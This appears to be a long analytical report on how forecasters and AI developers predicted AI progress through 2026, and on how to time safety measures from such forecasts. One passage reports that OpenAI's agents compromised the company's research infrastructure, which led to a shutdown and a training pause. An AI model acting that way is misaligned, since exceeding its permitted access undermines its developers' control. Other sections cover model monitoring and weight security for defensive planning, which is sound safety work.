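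Panellists who gave low probabilities relied on the historical record. Mathematicians had solved one of the seven problems in the 25 years since the prizes began. At that rate, the chance of another solution by the end of 2030 would be about 19%, close to the experts' 20%. A base rate is a sensible starting point when conditions stay the same, but AI could do research mathematics in almost none of those 25 years.

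Todd, a writer on AI who had joined the panel, gave only a 7% chance by December 2027. Todd had expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new ideas. By October 2026 AI had solved hundreds of other open problems, and mathematicians were adopting it quickly. The share of new mathematics preprints that acknowledged using AI rose from 4% in April to 25% in August, according to Epoch AI's *AI in math*.

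A forecasting question can be worded so that it officially resolves years after the event it asks about. *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024), on the public forecasting site Metaculus, had a median of December 2035 from 17 forecasters. It requires that the AI work independently and that a peer-reviewed journal publish the proof. A forecaster who expected AI to solve a problem in 2026, but expected journals to be slow to publish the proof, could reasonably have given a date several years later.

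Benchmark scores also rose faster than the panel expected. Todd predicted that the best FrontierMath score would be 32% at the end of 2026, which was higher than most panellists' forecasts. The actual best score was already 40% at the end of 2025 and reached 94% by September 2026. Only 23% of the experts had expected AI to solve the benchmark by 2030, according to Aigazine.

Part of this rise may come from repairs to the test. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that a June 2026 update addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Before the update, a correct answer to a faulty problem could have been marked wrong, so earlier and later scores are not strictly comparable. The forecasts were still too low, since the 40% predates the repairs.

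The panel made a similar error on LiveCodeBench Pro, a competition programming benchmark. Todd's forecast of 23% for the end of 2026 was well above the average for experts, superforecasters and the public, but the best model reached 53% a year before that date. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the most optimistic quarter of superforecasters expected at least 60% on the benchmark's hard problems by 2030. Even they seem to have allowed about five years for progress that was nearly complete at the end of 2025.

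### The scenario that ran too fast

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025) is the best-known forecast that erred in the other direction. It describes how AI might automate programming, then AI research, and reach superintelligence by the end of 2027. It includes many numerical predictions, so the forecasters could check them against events.

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared each result with the pace predicted in the AI 2027 scenario in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. They estimated that overall progress was about 65% as fast as predicted, then raised this to about 75% in July after more data came in. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gave a range of 70% to 90%.

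These percentages imply dates for the scenario's takeoff, the period from full automation of coding to superintelligence. In the scenario, it starts about 21 months after publication and ends about 33 months after. At 65% of that pace, it would start after 32 months and end after 51, running from late 2027 to mid-2029. At 75%, it would run from about August 2027 to December 2028. These dates assume a constant pace. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo expected growth in compute and staff to slow, and moved their estimate of the takeoff to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

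The overall figure hides large differences between predictions:

| Measure | Scenario | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85%, up from 72% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |

The result also depends on the method of averaging. Averages over categories of prediction gave 58% to 66% in February, while the individual predictions had a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. METR's 80% time horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of the intended forecast, but only 0.66 times the pace shown in the published graph, which contained an error.

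The authors graded their own predictions, and some results depended on their own estimates. For example, they marked AI's contribution to research speed as behind schedule mainly because they had lowered their estimate of how much AI was already helping in early 2025. But they published every prediction and its outcome in a spreadsheet, so others can repeat the grading with different choices.

Kokotajlo and colleagues explain that 2027 was their single most likely year for human-level AI, but their median dates were somewhat later. Progress at three quarters of the scenario's pace therefore doesn't mean that their forecasts were too fast. When the most likely year comes before the median, the chance of human-level AI arriving by that year is less than even, so a reader who wanted a planning date needed the full distribution.

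The team's later forecasts changed substantially. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) forecasts when a company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. Kokotajlo moved his median from late 2029 to mid-2028 in the first three months of 2026, and to November 2027 by August. In November 2026, after METR's report on Anthropic, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was already speeding up progress by an amount the scenario had predicted for five months later. Repeated revisions in the same direction suggest that each one was too small, though these came over less than a year and partly reflect the same fast trend.

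### Comparing the groups

Todd's article, published in October 2026, compares how well several groups predicted AI progress over the previous 18 months. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated it the most. AI experts came closer but also expected too little, while company leaders usually expected slightly too much. Todd suggests that a good rule would have been to expect whatever leaders promised within six months to take six to 18 months.

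This ranking is useful but fairly weak evidence. Todd chose the questions, and most of those with clear results concern mathematics, programming, time horizons and revenue, all of which grew exceptionally fast. Todd and most other forecasters also correctly expected little effect on employment and economic output by now. Company leaders rarely attach probabilities to their statements, so nobody can calculate a Brier score for them to compare with the panel's.

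Todd also had a stake in the answer, having argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of human-level AI by 2030. The article openly reports that three of Todd's five formal forecasts fell within the stated range and two were much too slow. But a participant's review of the debate is no substitute for scoring forecasts by a rule fixed in advance.

The larger problem is that these forecasts cover a period of fast progress, which favors people who always expect fast progress, whether or not they have any skill. Benchmarks for mathematics, programming and agents also rise together when models improve, so a dozen correct forecasts may reflect only one correct guess about the general pace. Separating skill from optimism would require a period of slower progress, or questions on which optimists are likely to be wrong. The existing record includes a few such questions. The AI Digest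 respondents overestimated SWE-bench Verified, and Cotra's predictions for 2025 were too high on every benchmark but one.

Superforecasters have since changed their minds more than experts have. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers a LEAP survey from April and May 2026, which repeated a question from nine months earlier about how AI would compare with past technologies by 2040. On a ten-point scale where electricity is 8 and agriculture is 9, the average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 among experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 among superforecasters. Superforecasters also expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2028, compared with 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public, so the earlier ranking of superforecasters as the group expecting the slowest progress is out of date.

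### Why so many forecasts were too low

Forecasters often started from an outdated number. The AI Digest survey gave respondents a figure of $4.7 billion for the three companies' annualised revenue, but OpenAI's part of it dated from August 2024. By December, OpenAI and Anthropic alone had revenue of about $6.4 billion. The median forecast of $16 billion was 3.4 times the survey's figure. The same growth from $6.4 billion would have given about $22 billion, so the old figure explains about two fifths of the shortfall. The rest came from underestimating growth, since revenue rose 4.8-fold in a year and many respondents had assumed it would double or triple.

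Some forecasters didn't extend the trend in past scores. Epoch AI read the few dozen explanations that people gave for their Cybench forecasts. Some respondents said the benchmark looked hard but didn't turn that impression into a number. Others thought developers would avoid publishing high hacking scores. It would have been better to start with the current score and the trend in past results, then make any adjustments and write them down.

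The biggest mistake was expecting a return to slower growth. In early 2025, nobody could be sure whether the faster trend since 2024 would last, so Todd often chose a figure halfway between the fast and slow trends. That was reasonable then, but these figures turned out too low.

In the spring of 2026, panellists in the LEAP survey were told that the current 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours and forecast the longest one by the end of the year. The medians were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. With eight and a half months left in the year, the experts' median implies doubling about every seven months, which is METR's average for 2019 to 2025. A four-month doubling, close to METR's trend since 2023, would have given about 6.5 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

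GPT-6 Astra may also have reached the eight-hour milestone early. In November, METR estimated its 80% horizon at roughly 7 to 10 hours, although METR had changed its tasks by then.

Forecasters can avoid the first two mistakes by routinely checking the latest score and its trend. The third is harder to avoid, because trends sometimes slow down, and someone who predicts slightly faster progress after every surprise will eventually overshoot. Tadepalli thinks that people who now expect superintelligence in 2027 are already updating too quickly. A forecaster who expects a slowdown should say when it will start, why, and how likely it is, so that the next few results can count for or against the prediction.

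### Whether AI systems forecast as well as people

AI systems now forecast ordinary events about as well as the best people. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July 2026, the leading system, from the company Cassi AI, was statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. A weakness of the comparison is that the superforecasters had last made predictions for the benchmark in 2024, on different questions.

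*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) describes a more direct contest with a similar result. Ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The gap had been 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Four of the ten professionals still ranked above every individual AI system.

Critics object that AI systems may be copying the crowd. Half of ForecastBench's questions come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and the benchmark shows forecasters a recent market price. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculated what a forecaster would score on these questions by submitting that price unchanged:

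| Forecaster | Score on market questions |
|---|---|
| Benchmark's own test models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Submitting the price unchanged | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi AI's system | 76.6 |

Without the price, the test models did little better than a forecaster who answers 50% to everything. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the price. None did significantly better after Dominus corrected for the number of tests, although Cassi AI's system and the superforecasters came close. The objection therefore applies strongly to most AI entries but only weakly to the best one. The superforecasters also saw the prices, and some used them.

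Many capability questions have no active prediction market, so an AI system would have to rely more on its own judgement to forecast them. Alexander (2026) also points out in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that researchers still need to learn how well these systems handle less common kinds of question, such as conditional ones. For example, a safety team might ask what a model could do if its developer tripled the compute for reinforcement learning.

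## Judging what developers predict about their own models

A developer knows whether it is about to triple its compute for reinforcement learning, while outside forecasters can only guess, so the developer's predictions ought to be better. But developers also sell the models they are predicting, lobby governments about them, and often decide for themselves whether a prediction came true. The fairest way to judge developers' predictions is to take those with dates, choose a test for each, and check whether it came true.

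### AI writing 90% of the code

In March 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered a question about jobs at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, by saying he expected AI to be "writing 90 percent of the code" in "three to six months". In twelve months, he said, it "may" be writing essentially all of it, although programmers would still decide what the code should do (CFR transcript, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*).

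Amodei didn't specify whose code he meant or how to count it, and the result depends on both. After six months, The Information asked Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, to grade the prediction for the whole industry, and Claude gave it an F. In *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety group Redwood Research, more charitably treated it as a prediction about Anthropic alone. Anthropic published its own figure in June 2026, in *When AI builds itself*.

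| What one counts | Date | Share written by AI |
|---|---|---|
| All code, whole industry | Autumn 2025 | About 40% |
| Code that reaches production, whole industry | Autumn 2025 | 20% to 25% |
| Code merged into Anthropic's codebase | October 2025 | About 50% |
| All useful code at Anthropic, including scripts run once | October 2025 | Probably closer to 90% than to 50% |
| Code merged into Anthropic's codebase | May 2026 | Over 80% |

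The industry figures are Claude's estimates from surveys, and Greenblatt's figures for October rest partly on private conversations with staff. Still, on the usual meaning, which is lines merged into the codebase, the prediction failed. It was close to true after 14 months, more than twice the longest time Amodei had allowed. (The May figure probably understates AI's share, because Anthropic cannot trace every line and some of the rest comes from other automatic tools.)

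Missing a date like this is forgivable. Greenblatt reads "three to six months" as roughly a 65% chance of success within six months, and predictions made with 65% confidence should fail about a third of the time. Amodei's later claims are more worrying. In October 2025 he told Marc Benioff, who runs the software company Salesforce, that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic. Journalists reported that statement, but when Benioff asked whether AI wrote 90% of all the company's code, Amodei replied that it did on many teams, though not uniformly.

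Greenblatt concludes that Amodei's off-the-cuff remarks deserve little trust. He does trust precise claims in Anthropic's system cards, the reports of test results that developers publish with their models, because those claims go through more checks before publication.

No result could have falsified the twelve-month part of the prediction, because Amodei used the word "may". In January, Nolan (2026) reported in *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code* that Boris Cherny, who runs Anthropic's coding tool, had not written any code for over two months. But that was one engineer's experience, and four months later the company-wide figure was still well short of "essentially all".

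Even a correct prediction would have revealed little about the pace of research. In autumn 2025, when AI was writing perhaps half of Anthropic's merged code, staff estimated that it made them only 20% to 40% faster.

### "Powerful AI" by early 2027

In the same month, Anthropic sent the White House its recommendations for a national AI plan. It predicted "powerful AI", meaning systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most fields and can work alone for days or weeks on anything a person can do at a computer.

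Anthropic worded this prediction in several ways, as Greenblatt points out in a second essay for Redwood Research. In a blog post about the recommendations, it wrote that "we expect" such systems in late 2026 or early 2027, which suggests a better than even chance by spring 2027. In the recommendations themselves, it wrote only that they "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027", and gave no probability. At the Council on Foreign Relations, Amodei gave it two, three or maybe four years, with 70% or 80% confidence, so his range extends to March 2029. If powerful AI arrives in 2028, that would fit Amodei's answer but not the blog post.

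Greenblatt tried to make the blog post's version testable. He assumed that Anthropic meant a probability of about 50%, then listed what such systems should be able to do:

- carry out AI research with virtually no human help, at least as fast as people would
- do nearly all the remote research work of a company in most scientific fields
- do the vast majority of office jobs that people can do remotely

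If AI obviously cannot do any of these by the start of July 2027, the prediction has failed. AI research is the clearest test, since developers will automate it as soon as they can and their staff will know whether they have succeeded. In autumn 2025, Greenblatt put the chance that the prediction would come true at about 6%.

A result in July 2027 comes too late for anyone who has to prepare, so he also worked out what should happen on the way. He knew of no intermediate predictions from Anthropic that went beyond the share of code. Instead he took the timetable of the *AI 2027* scenario and squeezed it to about 60% of its length:

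| Date | Speed-up of research engineers | Work that AI can do |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 1.8 times | Most one-day engineering tasks |
| June 2026 | Almost 3 times | Most two-week tasks |
| September 2026 | About 5 times | Most tasks that take many months |
| December 2026 | Not given here | All research engineering |
| February 2027 | Not given here | All AI research |
| March 2027 | Not given here | Everything on the list above |

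Progress is on or ahead of this timetable, judging by staff's own estimates of their speed. In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 people on its research teams, and the median respondent reported getting about four times as much done with the Mythos Preview model as without AI. The figure was about twelve times in the informal polls that METR saw in October.

Task results are less favorable to the prediction. Greenblatt estimates a model's horizon on tasks inside a company by halving METR's figure, which reduces GPT-6 Astra's horizon from a working week to about two and a half days. That is past the milestone for March but far short of the one for September. Task results deserve more weight here than people's own estimates of how much AI speeds them up, because people are poor judges of this. METR also found this autumn that AI could not yet contribute very much on its own to the most important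 parts of training at Anthropic. The prediction will therefore probably fail in July 2027.

Greenblatt was also too cautious. His trend implied a METR horizon of 16 hours at the end of 2026, and METR's estimate is already about 40, so his forecast was too low by a little over one doubling. If "many months" means at least 500 hours of work, the September milestone was too high by more than four doublings. But Greenblatt reconstructed that milestone himself, and Anthropic could fairly reply that it never made such a promise.

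### OpenAI's research intern

In October 2025, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, set deadlines of September 2026 for an intern-level AI research assistant and March 2028 for a more capable automated researcher. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, described these as internal goals and warned that "we absolutely may be quite wrong about them".

On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced that, "according to our measurements", it had met the first deadline. It defined a research intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

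This definition sets no success rate and no limit on how much direction the human gives. Later that month, OpenAI's research lead Tejal Patwardhan told developers that the models completed more than a third of day-long research tasks with no human help (Constantin, 2026, *'We now have an AI research intern'*). An agent that completes a third of one-day tasks should complete about 4% of three-day tasks on Ord's constant-failure model, or about 17% on a METR-style curve as shallow as GPT-5's. So an AI intern that could finish most of its multi-day tasks unaided did not exist in September, but one that could finish some of them with regular help probably did.

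OpenAI met its goal by its own definition, but outsiders can't check much more than that. OpenAI wrote the definition, chose the tasks, built the AI classifier that graded them and announced the result. To its credit, it also published data that make the achievement look less impressive.

### The small discoveries of 2026

A month after setting those deadlines, OpenAI made a prediction that turned out much too low. In *AI progress and recommendations* (2025), it expected AI in 2026 to be "capable of making very small discoveries" and was "pretty confident" of more significant ones in 2028 and beyond.

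Patwardhan says that by September 2026, OpenAI's models had helped solve more than 100 mathematics problems that had been open for decades. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #196* that in November, Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Anthropic then used Claude to cut the computer-checkable proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000.

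The prediction for 2026 was literally right, since a system that can prove the Riemann hypothesis can also make very small discoveries. But nobody who read it alongside the prediction for 2028 would have prepared for such a system. OpenAI's forecast put progress in mathematics at least a year too late, and much of the evidence against it came from OpenAI's own models. The forecast may be more accurate for other sciences, because a computer can't check a drug the way it can check a proof.

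### Other dated predictions

Taylor's *2025 in AI predictions* collects dozens of forecasts by researchers, executives and commentators. The table gives grades for three of them, all from people at developers. It also includes a promise Pachocki made when OpenAI released GPT-5.5, reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist says AI progress has been "surprisingly slow"*.

| Who and when | Prediction | Possible test | Outcome |
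|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk (xAI), 2024 | AI "smarter than any single human" in 2025 | AI beats the best person at every mental task | Wrong |
| Julian Schrittwieser (Anthropic), 2025 | Models can work alone for eight hours by mid-2026 | METR's time horizon | Right at 50% success, wrong at 80% |
| Mustafa Suleyman (Microsoft), 2025 | AI that can act "over infinitely long time horizons" by the end of 2026 | None | Cannot be checked |
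| Jakub Pachocki (OpenAI), April 2026 | "extremely significant improvements in the medium term" | None | Cannot be checked |

The only number missing from Schrittwieser's prediction was a success rate. METR put Mythos Preview's time horizon at 16 hours or more at 50% success and about 3 hours at 80%, so whether the prediction is true for this model depends on which rate is used.

Taylor graded twelve predictions about 2025, most of them by people outside the large developers. Only one was plainly correct, and it came from Gary Marcus, a well-known sceptic. Most of the others overestimated progress. As Taylor warns, this was a convenience sample, and people who make bold predictions about the coming year tend to expect a lot from it. We therefore can't use these results to estimate how often an ordinary developer's forecast is wrong.

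### What developers know about a model before they test it

The most useful predictions for safety planning would be about a specific ability of a specific model, made before training starts. Public examples are rare. The best-known forecast, OpenAI's for GPT-4, was of the model's loss rather than an ability.

Amodei came close to such a prediction in March 2025. Anthropic's third AI safety level, ASL-3, covers models that could let an unskilled person do things with biological weapons that would otherwise take a PhD in virology. He said "we may actually hit that this year". In May, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards. The company called this a precaution in the system card, because it had not established that the model needed them but could not rule it out. So the prediction was about right, and it gave the company some warning of which safeguards to finish first.

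Developers have also discovered important abilities late. OpenAI learned what its AI agents could do from an incident on its own computers. On 20 July 2026, it shut down part of its training system after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and it then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. The evidence that led it to restrict its Astra model in August also emerged after researchers had started using it.

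Anthropic's Mythos Preview may be a similar case. The model found over ten thousand serious software flaws in its first weeks of use in a security project. In June, Amodei described the very real risks that frontier models pose to cybersecurity as a "discovery". The word suggests surprise, but it doesn't establish when Anthropic learned of these risks or what the company had expected.

Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that a developer can test a model and let government testers try it, but that nobody truly knows what it can do until a million people are using it. He hoped that early signs of a danger in one model would appear in the previous model. A developer can forecast a danger when such signs appear, but otherwise it needs safeguards inside the company before any test has shown a need for them.

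### Incentives in both directions

Developers can gain from making progress look fast. Fortune (2026) observed that Anthropic published its June warning about self-improving AI while the company was worth almost $1 trillion and preparing to sell shares to the public. Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, accused the big companies of jumping on a "hype train", according to Scientific American. Amodei also has a personal reason to present his earlier predictions as correct.

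Developers can also gain from making their models look weak. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic accepted that it would have to write more comprehensive reports if it became less sure that Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't automate research. In the document that forecast very small discoveries, OpenAI argued that most developers of models at around the current level should face minimal extra regulation, and a modest forecast supports that argument. This doesn't prove that OpenAI deliberately lowered its forecast, and the same document describes the risks of superintelligence as potentially catastrophic.

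Investors do not always reward speed. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic's shares rose when it announced in November 2026 that it would delay its next model. So a reader can't tell which way a company's forecast leans just from knowing that the company has something to sell. The reader has to work out what the company would gain from each answer to the particular question.

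### Vague wording, self-grading and selection

Incentives are a bigger problem when a prediction is vague, because its author can decide afterwards what it meant. Amodei's "90 percent of the code" was wrong if it meant lines merged at Anthropic, but may have been right if it meant every useful script. The choice need not be dishonest, since someone who believed the prediction will naturally think of the teams where it came true.

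A company that grades its own predictions faces the same temptation, and using an AI grader adds another possible source of error. A Claude model judged the sessions behind Anthropic's figure of 76% success on its staff's most open-ended coding tasks in May 2026. OpenAI uses its classifier in a similar way. These graders may be accurate, but to show this, the companies would need to have people grade a random sample of the same sessions without seeing the AI's verdict.

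Selection can mislead even when each published statement is true. Suppose ten employees each make an independent public guess with a one in five chance of being right. There is an 89% chance that at least one is right, and people will quote that one.

The choice of test cases can have an even larger effect. Anthropic took 129 moments in real research sessions just before a researcher went off course, and asked its models what to do next. A separate Claude model, which could see how each session had turned out, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64% of the time. At 127 other moments, where the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. Anthropic published both results, the second in a footnote. Anyone who saw only the first would think the model already had better judgement than the researchers.

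Outside review helps only if the reviewer can publish. METR reviewed Anthropic's February risk report under an agreement that let Anthropic veto the whole review. Anthropic did not use the veto and removed nothing, but readers cannot know about reviews that a company has blocked.

Weak elicitation causes a different kind of error, because it leaves both the developer and the public unaware of an ability. On SWE-bench Verified, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved nearly twice as many problems in the best public set-up as it did with simple tools. A forecast that starts from the lower score will be too low even if the trend is right. Anthropic's February report was open to this error because it relied on employees to imagine what better tools might add to a model that some of them had barely used.

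### Asking the staff

By February 2026, Opus 4.6 had reached the top of most of Anthropic's autonomy tests, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees to judge whether the model could automate AI research. METR examined this survey in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May.

The crucial question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. This is a proper forecast about a named model, but the lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". The result would therefore have been the same whether all 16 employees put the chance at 40% or at 1%.

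Five of the 16 initially chose a higher answer. Anthropic messaged those five to ask what they meant, and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR saw only summaries of these exchanges and found no sign of strong pressure. However, following up only the answers that imply high risk tends to push the total down, because nobody asks the other eleven whether their answers were too low.

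One of the five never directly answered the question. Anthropic still wrote that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. METR listed this as a significant problem. An accurate summary would have been that fifteen participants thought the model was less likely than not to meet the threshold, some only after a follow-up, and one had not answered.

The survey's wording also gave respondents a hint. They could read in its title and first line that the company would use it to decide whether the model had reached the next safety level. The crucial question was in a table about abilities that "we don't expect to see" within three months.

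METR also objected to Anthropic's argument that the risk was low because the model could not fully automate research, a problem that better questions would not fix. METR's objection was that progress could still speed up enormously if AI did all the coding, experiments and analysis while people only chose the direction. Its autumn finding that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast, without full automation, seems to support this objection.

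METR still agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. It based this on its own tests of the model and on months of public use without a credible report of the model automating a dangerous field of research. Anthropic's conclusion was therefore right, although the evidence it gave could not support it. For future surveys, METR suggested letting respondents give any percentage, asking more people, wording the questions neutrally, and recording how long each respondent had used the model.

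METR distrusts such surveys partly because of its randomised trial in early 2025, in which experienced programmers thought AI tools had made them about 20% faster when the tools had slowed them down by 19%. Those tools are far out of date, and today's probably do save time. But the programmers got the direction of the effect wrong even though they had just finished the work, so a company shouldn't base a safety decision on its staff's estimates of how much AI speeds them up.

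### The case for listening to developers

Outsiders would not necessarily do better. In Todd's comparison, company leaders had recently erred less than most other groups. The 90% prediction fits that finding. It came true months late, but someone who had dismissed it would have been badly unprepared for programming a year later.

Developers also see results before anyone else. In September 2026, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing "drastically fast" since roughly the summer. About two months later, after seeing confidential data, METR published its finding that Anthropic's progress had doubled. Public scores were already rising quickly, so this advantage was small, but two months' extra notice is useful to someone who needs six months to build a safeguard.

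Developers' control over their own plans is a bigger advantage. In late November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) announced further steps to slow down. *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that Anthropic moved the start of pretraining from November to January and will wait 14 days before using a new model to help improve later ones. No trend line could have predicted this, so an outsider who forecast the date of the next Claude model in October would have been off by at least six weeks.

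Developers can partly make some of their predictions come true because they control the work. OpenAI could direct staff and compute towards an automated research intern because it had announced one, so its deadline was better evidence than an outsider's guess of the same date. A company can also make its own forecast fail by becoming more cautious. A safety team should treat a developer's schedule as a plan that may change, and should look for evidence before relying on its predictions about what a model will be able to do.

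### Wrong predictions and uncheckable ones

A developer's prediction that turns out wrong is still useful, because it shows the size and direction of the error. If a chief executive's dated promises usually take twice as long as stated, a reader can double the stated time for the next one. Amodei's 90% prediction took about three times as long as the middle of his range. One case is too few to justify a correction, but ten would be enough to start making one.

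Pachocki's prediction of "extremely significant improvements in the medium term" is too vague to check, and he could repeat it every year without ever being wrong. Having few recorded misses is therefore not a good reason to trust a company more, because it may have made few predictions that anyone could check. Greenblatt worried that criticising Amodei would discourage executives from making specific predictions, and promised to praise those who make meaningful short-term ones in future.

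Seven questions separate a usable prediction from a vague one. Here they are for OpenAI's goal of an automated AI researcher by March 2028:

| Question | Answer for OpenAI's goal |
|---|---|
| What must the model do, how often, and with how much help? | Advance research on deep learning and alignment under human supervision. OpenAI gives no success rate and no limit on the supervision. |
| By what date, and how likely is it? | March 2028, with no probability. |
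| Is it a forecast or a goal? | A goal. OpenAI can put more compute into it, or slow down for safety. |
| What evidence supports it, and can outsiders see it? | Rising success on staff's research tasks. OpenAI publishes averages but not the tasks. |
| What does the developer gain if people believe it? | Investors and recruits, but also more attention from regulators. |
| How did its last similar prediction turn out? | It met the research intern goal on time, by its own definition. |
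| Who decides whether it came true? | OpenAI. |

These answers make the date good evidence of what OpenAI is planning for, but much weaker evidence of what its models will be able to do. OpenAI could fix most of this in one sentence, for example by giving a 60% chance that by 31 March 2028 one of its models will complete at least half of a random sample of month-long research projects without help. An outside tester would choose the sample and mark the results.

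## Working out when a safety measure must start

Even with a precise forecast, a safety team has to decide when to begin work based on how long the work takes and how much risk of being late the team will accept. If the forecast spans a wide range of dates, the right start date can be months earlier than the most likely date of the danger would suggest.

### From a forecast to a start date

The calculation has four inputs:

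- a probability distribution for when a model crosses the capability threshold, the level of ability at which the measure becomes necessary
- the lead time *L*, from the decision to begin until the measure works
- the delay *D* between the crossing and the moment someone notices it
- the accepted chance α of being late

Let *q*<sub>α</sub> be the date by which the forecast gives a probability α that a model has crossed the threshold. Then

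latest start = *q*<sub>α</sub> − *L*

Many forecasts extrapolate from published scores, so they predict when a test will reveal an ability rather than when a model first has it. When using such a forecast, the team should also subtract *D*.

Here is an invented example. A developer wants a monitoring system that stops customers from using its model to break into company networks, and the system will take 8 months to build. The developer's forecast for when a model will first be able to do this is lognormal, which means that the logarithm of the waiting time follows a bell curve. The median is 12 months and the 10th percentile is 5 months. On a bell curve, the 10th percentile is 1.28 standard deviations below the middle, so the spread σ is ln(12/5) / 1.28, or 0.68. If the system is ready after *r* months, the chance of being late is

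Φ(ln(*r*/12) / 0.68)

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a bell curve that lies below *x* standard deviations. Starting today gives *r* = 8 and Φ(−0.59), which is 28%.

| Work starts | System ready | Chance of being late | Chance if progress is twice as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months ago | In 5 months | 10% | 39% |
| Today | In 8 months | 28% | 66% |
| In 3 months | In 11 months | 45% | 81% |
| In 4 months | In 12 months | 50% | 84% |

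A developer that accepts only a 10% chance should have started three months ago. It can still look for a way to finish in five months, use a cruder filter in the meantime, or delay the model's release until the system is ready. Delaying release protects against misuse by customers, but not against theft of the weights or against what the model does inside the company.

Waiting three months to see what happens adds 17 percentage points to the risk of being late. The developer also learns little by waiting, because the chance of being late is still 44% even if no model has crossed the threshold by then.

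The last column halves every date in the forecast. A developer that gives this faster scenario a 30% chance should weight the two columns accordingly, which puts its risk from starting today at 39%. By coincidence, the risk is also 39% if the dates in the original forecast are for when a test will reveal the ability, and the test reveals it two months after it appears.

### Why the early tail matters more than the median

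A developer that sets the start date by subtracting the lead time from the median forecast will be late half the time. In the example, it would start in four months. If it starts today instead, its risk depends only on the probability that the crossing comes within 8 months. That risk would not change if a new argument led the developer to move some of the later probability from two years to ten.

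These three invented forecasts show how little the median reveals. The lead time is 8 months in each case.

| Median | 10th percentile | Chance of being late if work starts today | Latest start for a 10% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 8 months | 10% | Today |
| 12 months | 5 months | 28% | 3 months ago |
| 15 months | 3 months | 31% | 5 months ago |

The forecast with the latest median requires the earliest start because it is the least certain. When the lead time is shorter than the median, more uncertainty usually means starting sooner, though people often treat uncertainty about AI as a reason to wait.

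The early tail is also the hardest part of a forecast to check. If a forecaster's 10th percentiles are really 20th percentiles, an average of two in ten resolved forecasts would have the threshold crossed before the 10th-percentile date, instead of one, and nobody could distinguish that from bad luck. Past forecasts give some reason to widen the early tail for dangerous abilities. In the AI Digest survey, the median forecast was almost exactly right on FrontierMath but 20 percentage points too low on hacking competitions.

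Lead times are uncertain too, but random error in them matters less than a consistent overrun. If 8 months is only the median lead time, with a 10% chance of taking 12 months or more, the risk in the main example rises from 28% to 30%. If the project always takes 1.5 times as long as planned, the risk rises to 50%.

### How long real measures take

The best published lead times are for protecting model weights from thieves, who could run a stolen model without restrictions. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, Nevo, Lahav and colleagues (2024) identified about 38 ways to steal weights and defined five levels of security against increasingly capable attackers. They judged that a company could complete most of the urgent tasks within about a year if it prioritized them. These tasks include keeping all copies of the weights on a few monitored systems, cutting the number of people with access, and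 hiring outsiders to attempt a theft.

Security level 5 is meant to withstand the top-priority operations of the most capable states. Nevo and colleagues thought the necessary measures might take five years and no company could achieve this level in 2024. In *Security*, a talk hosted by the research group FAR.AI, a specialist estimated that most frontier developers were just finishing level 2 and moving to level 3, which covers attacks by criminal syndicates and disloyal employees.

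The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit set up in March 2025, wants level 5 to be possible by 2028 or 2029. Its first draft standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), concentrates on work that companies can't do at short notice, such as building shielded facilities and getting chip makers to add security features. Those features take years to develop, so a company has to approach the chip makers while they are still designing the chips.

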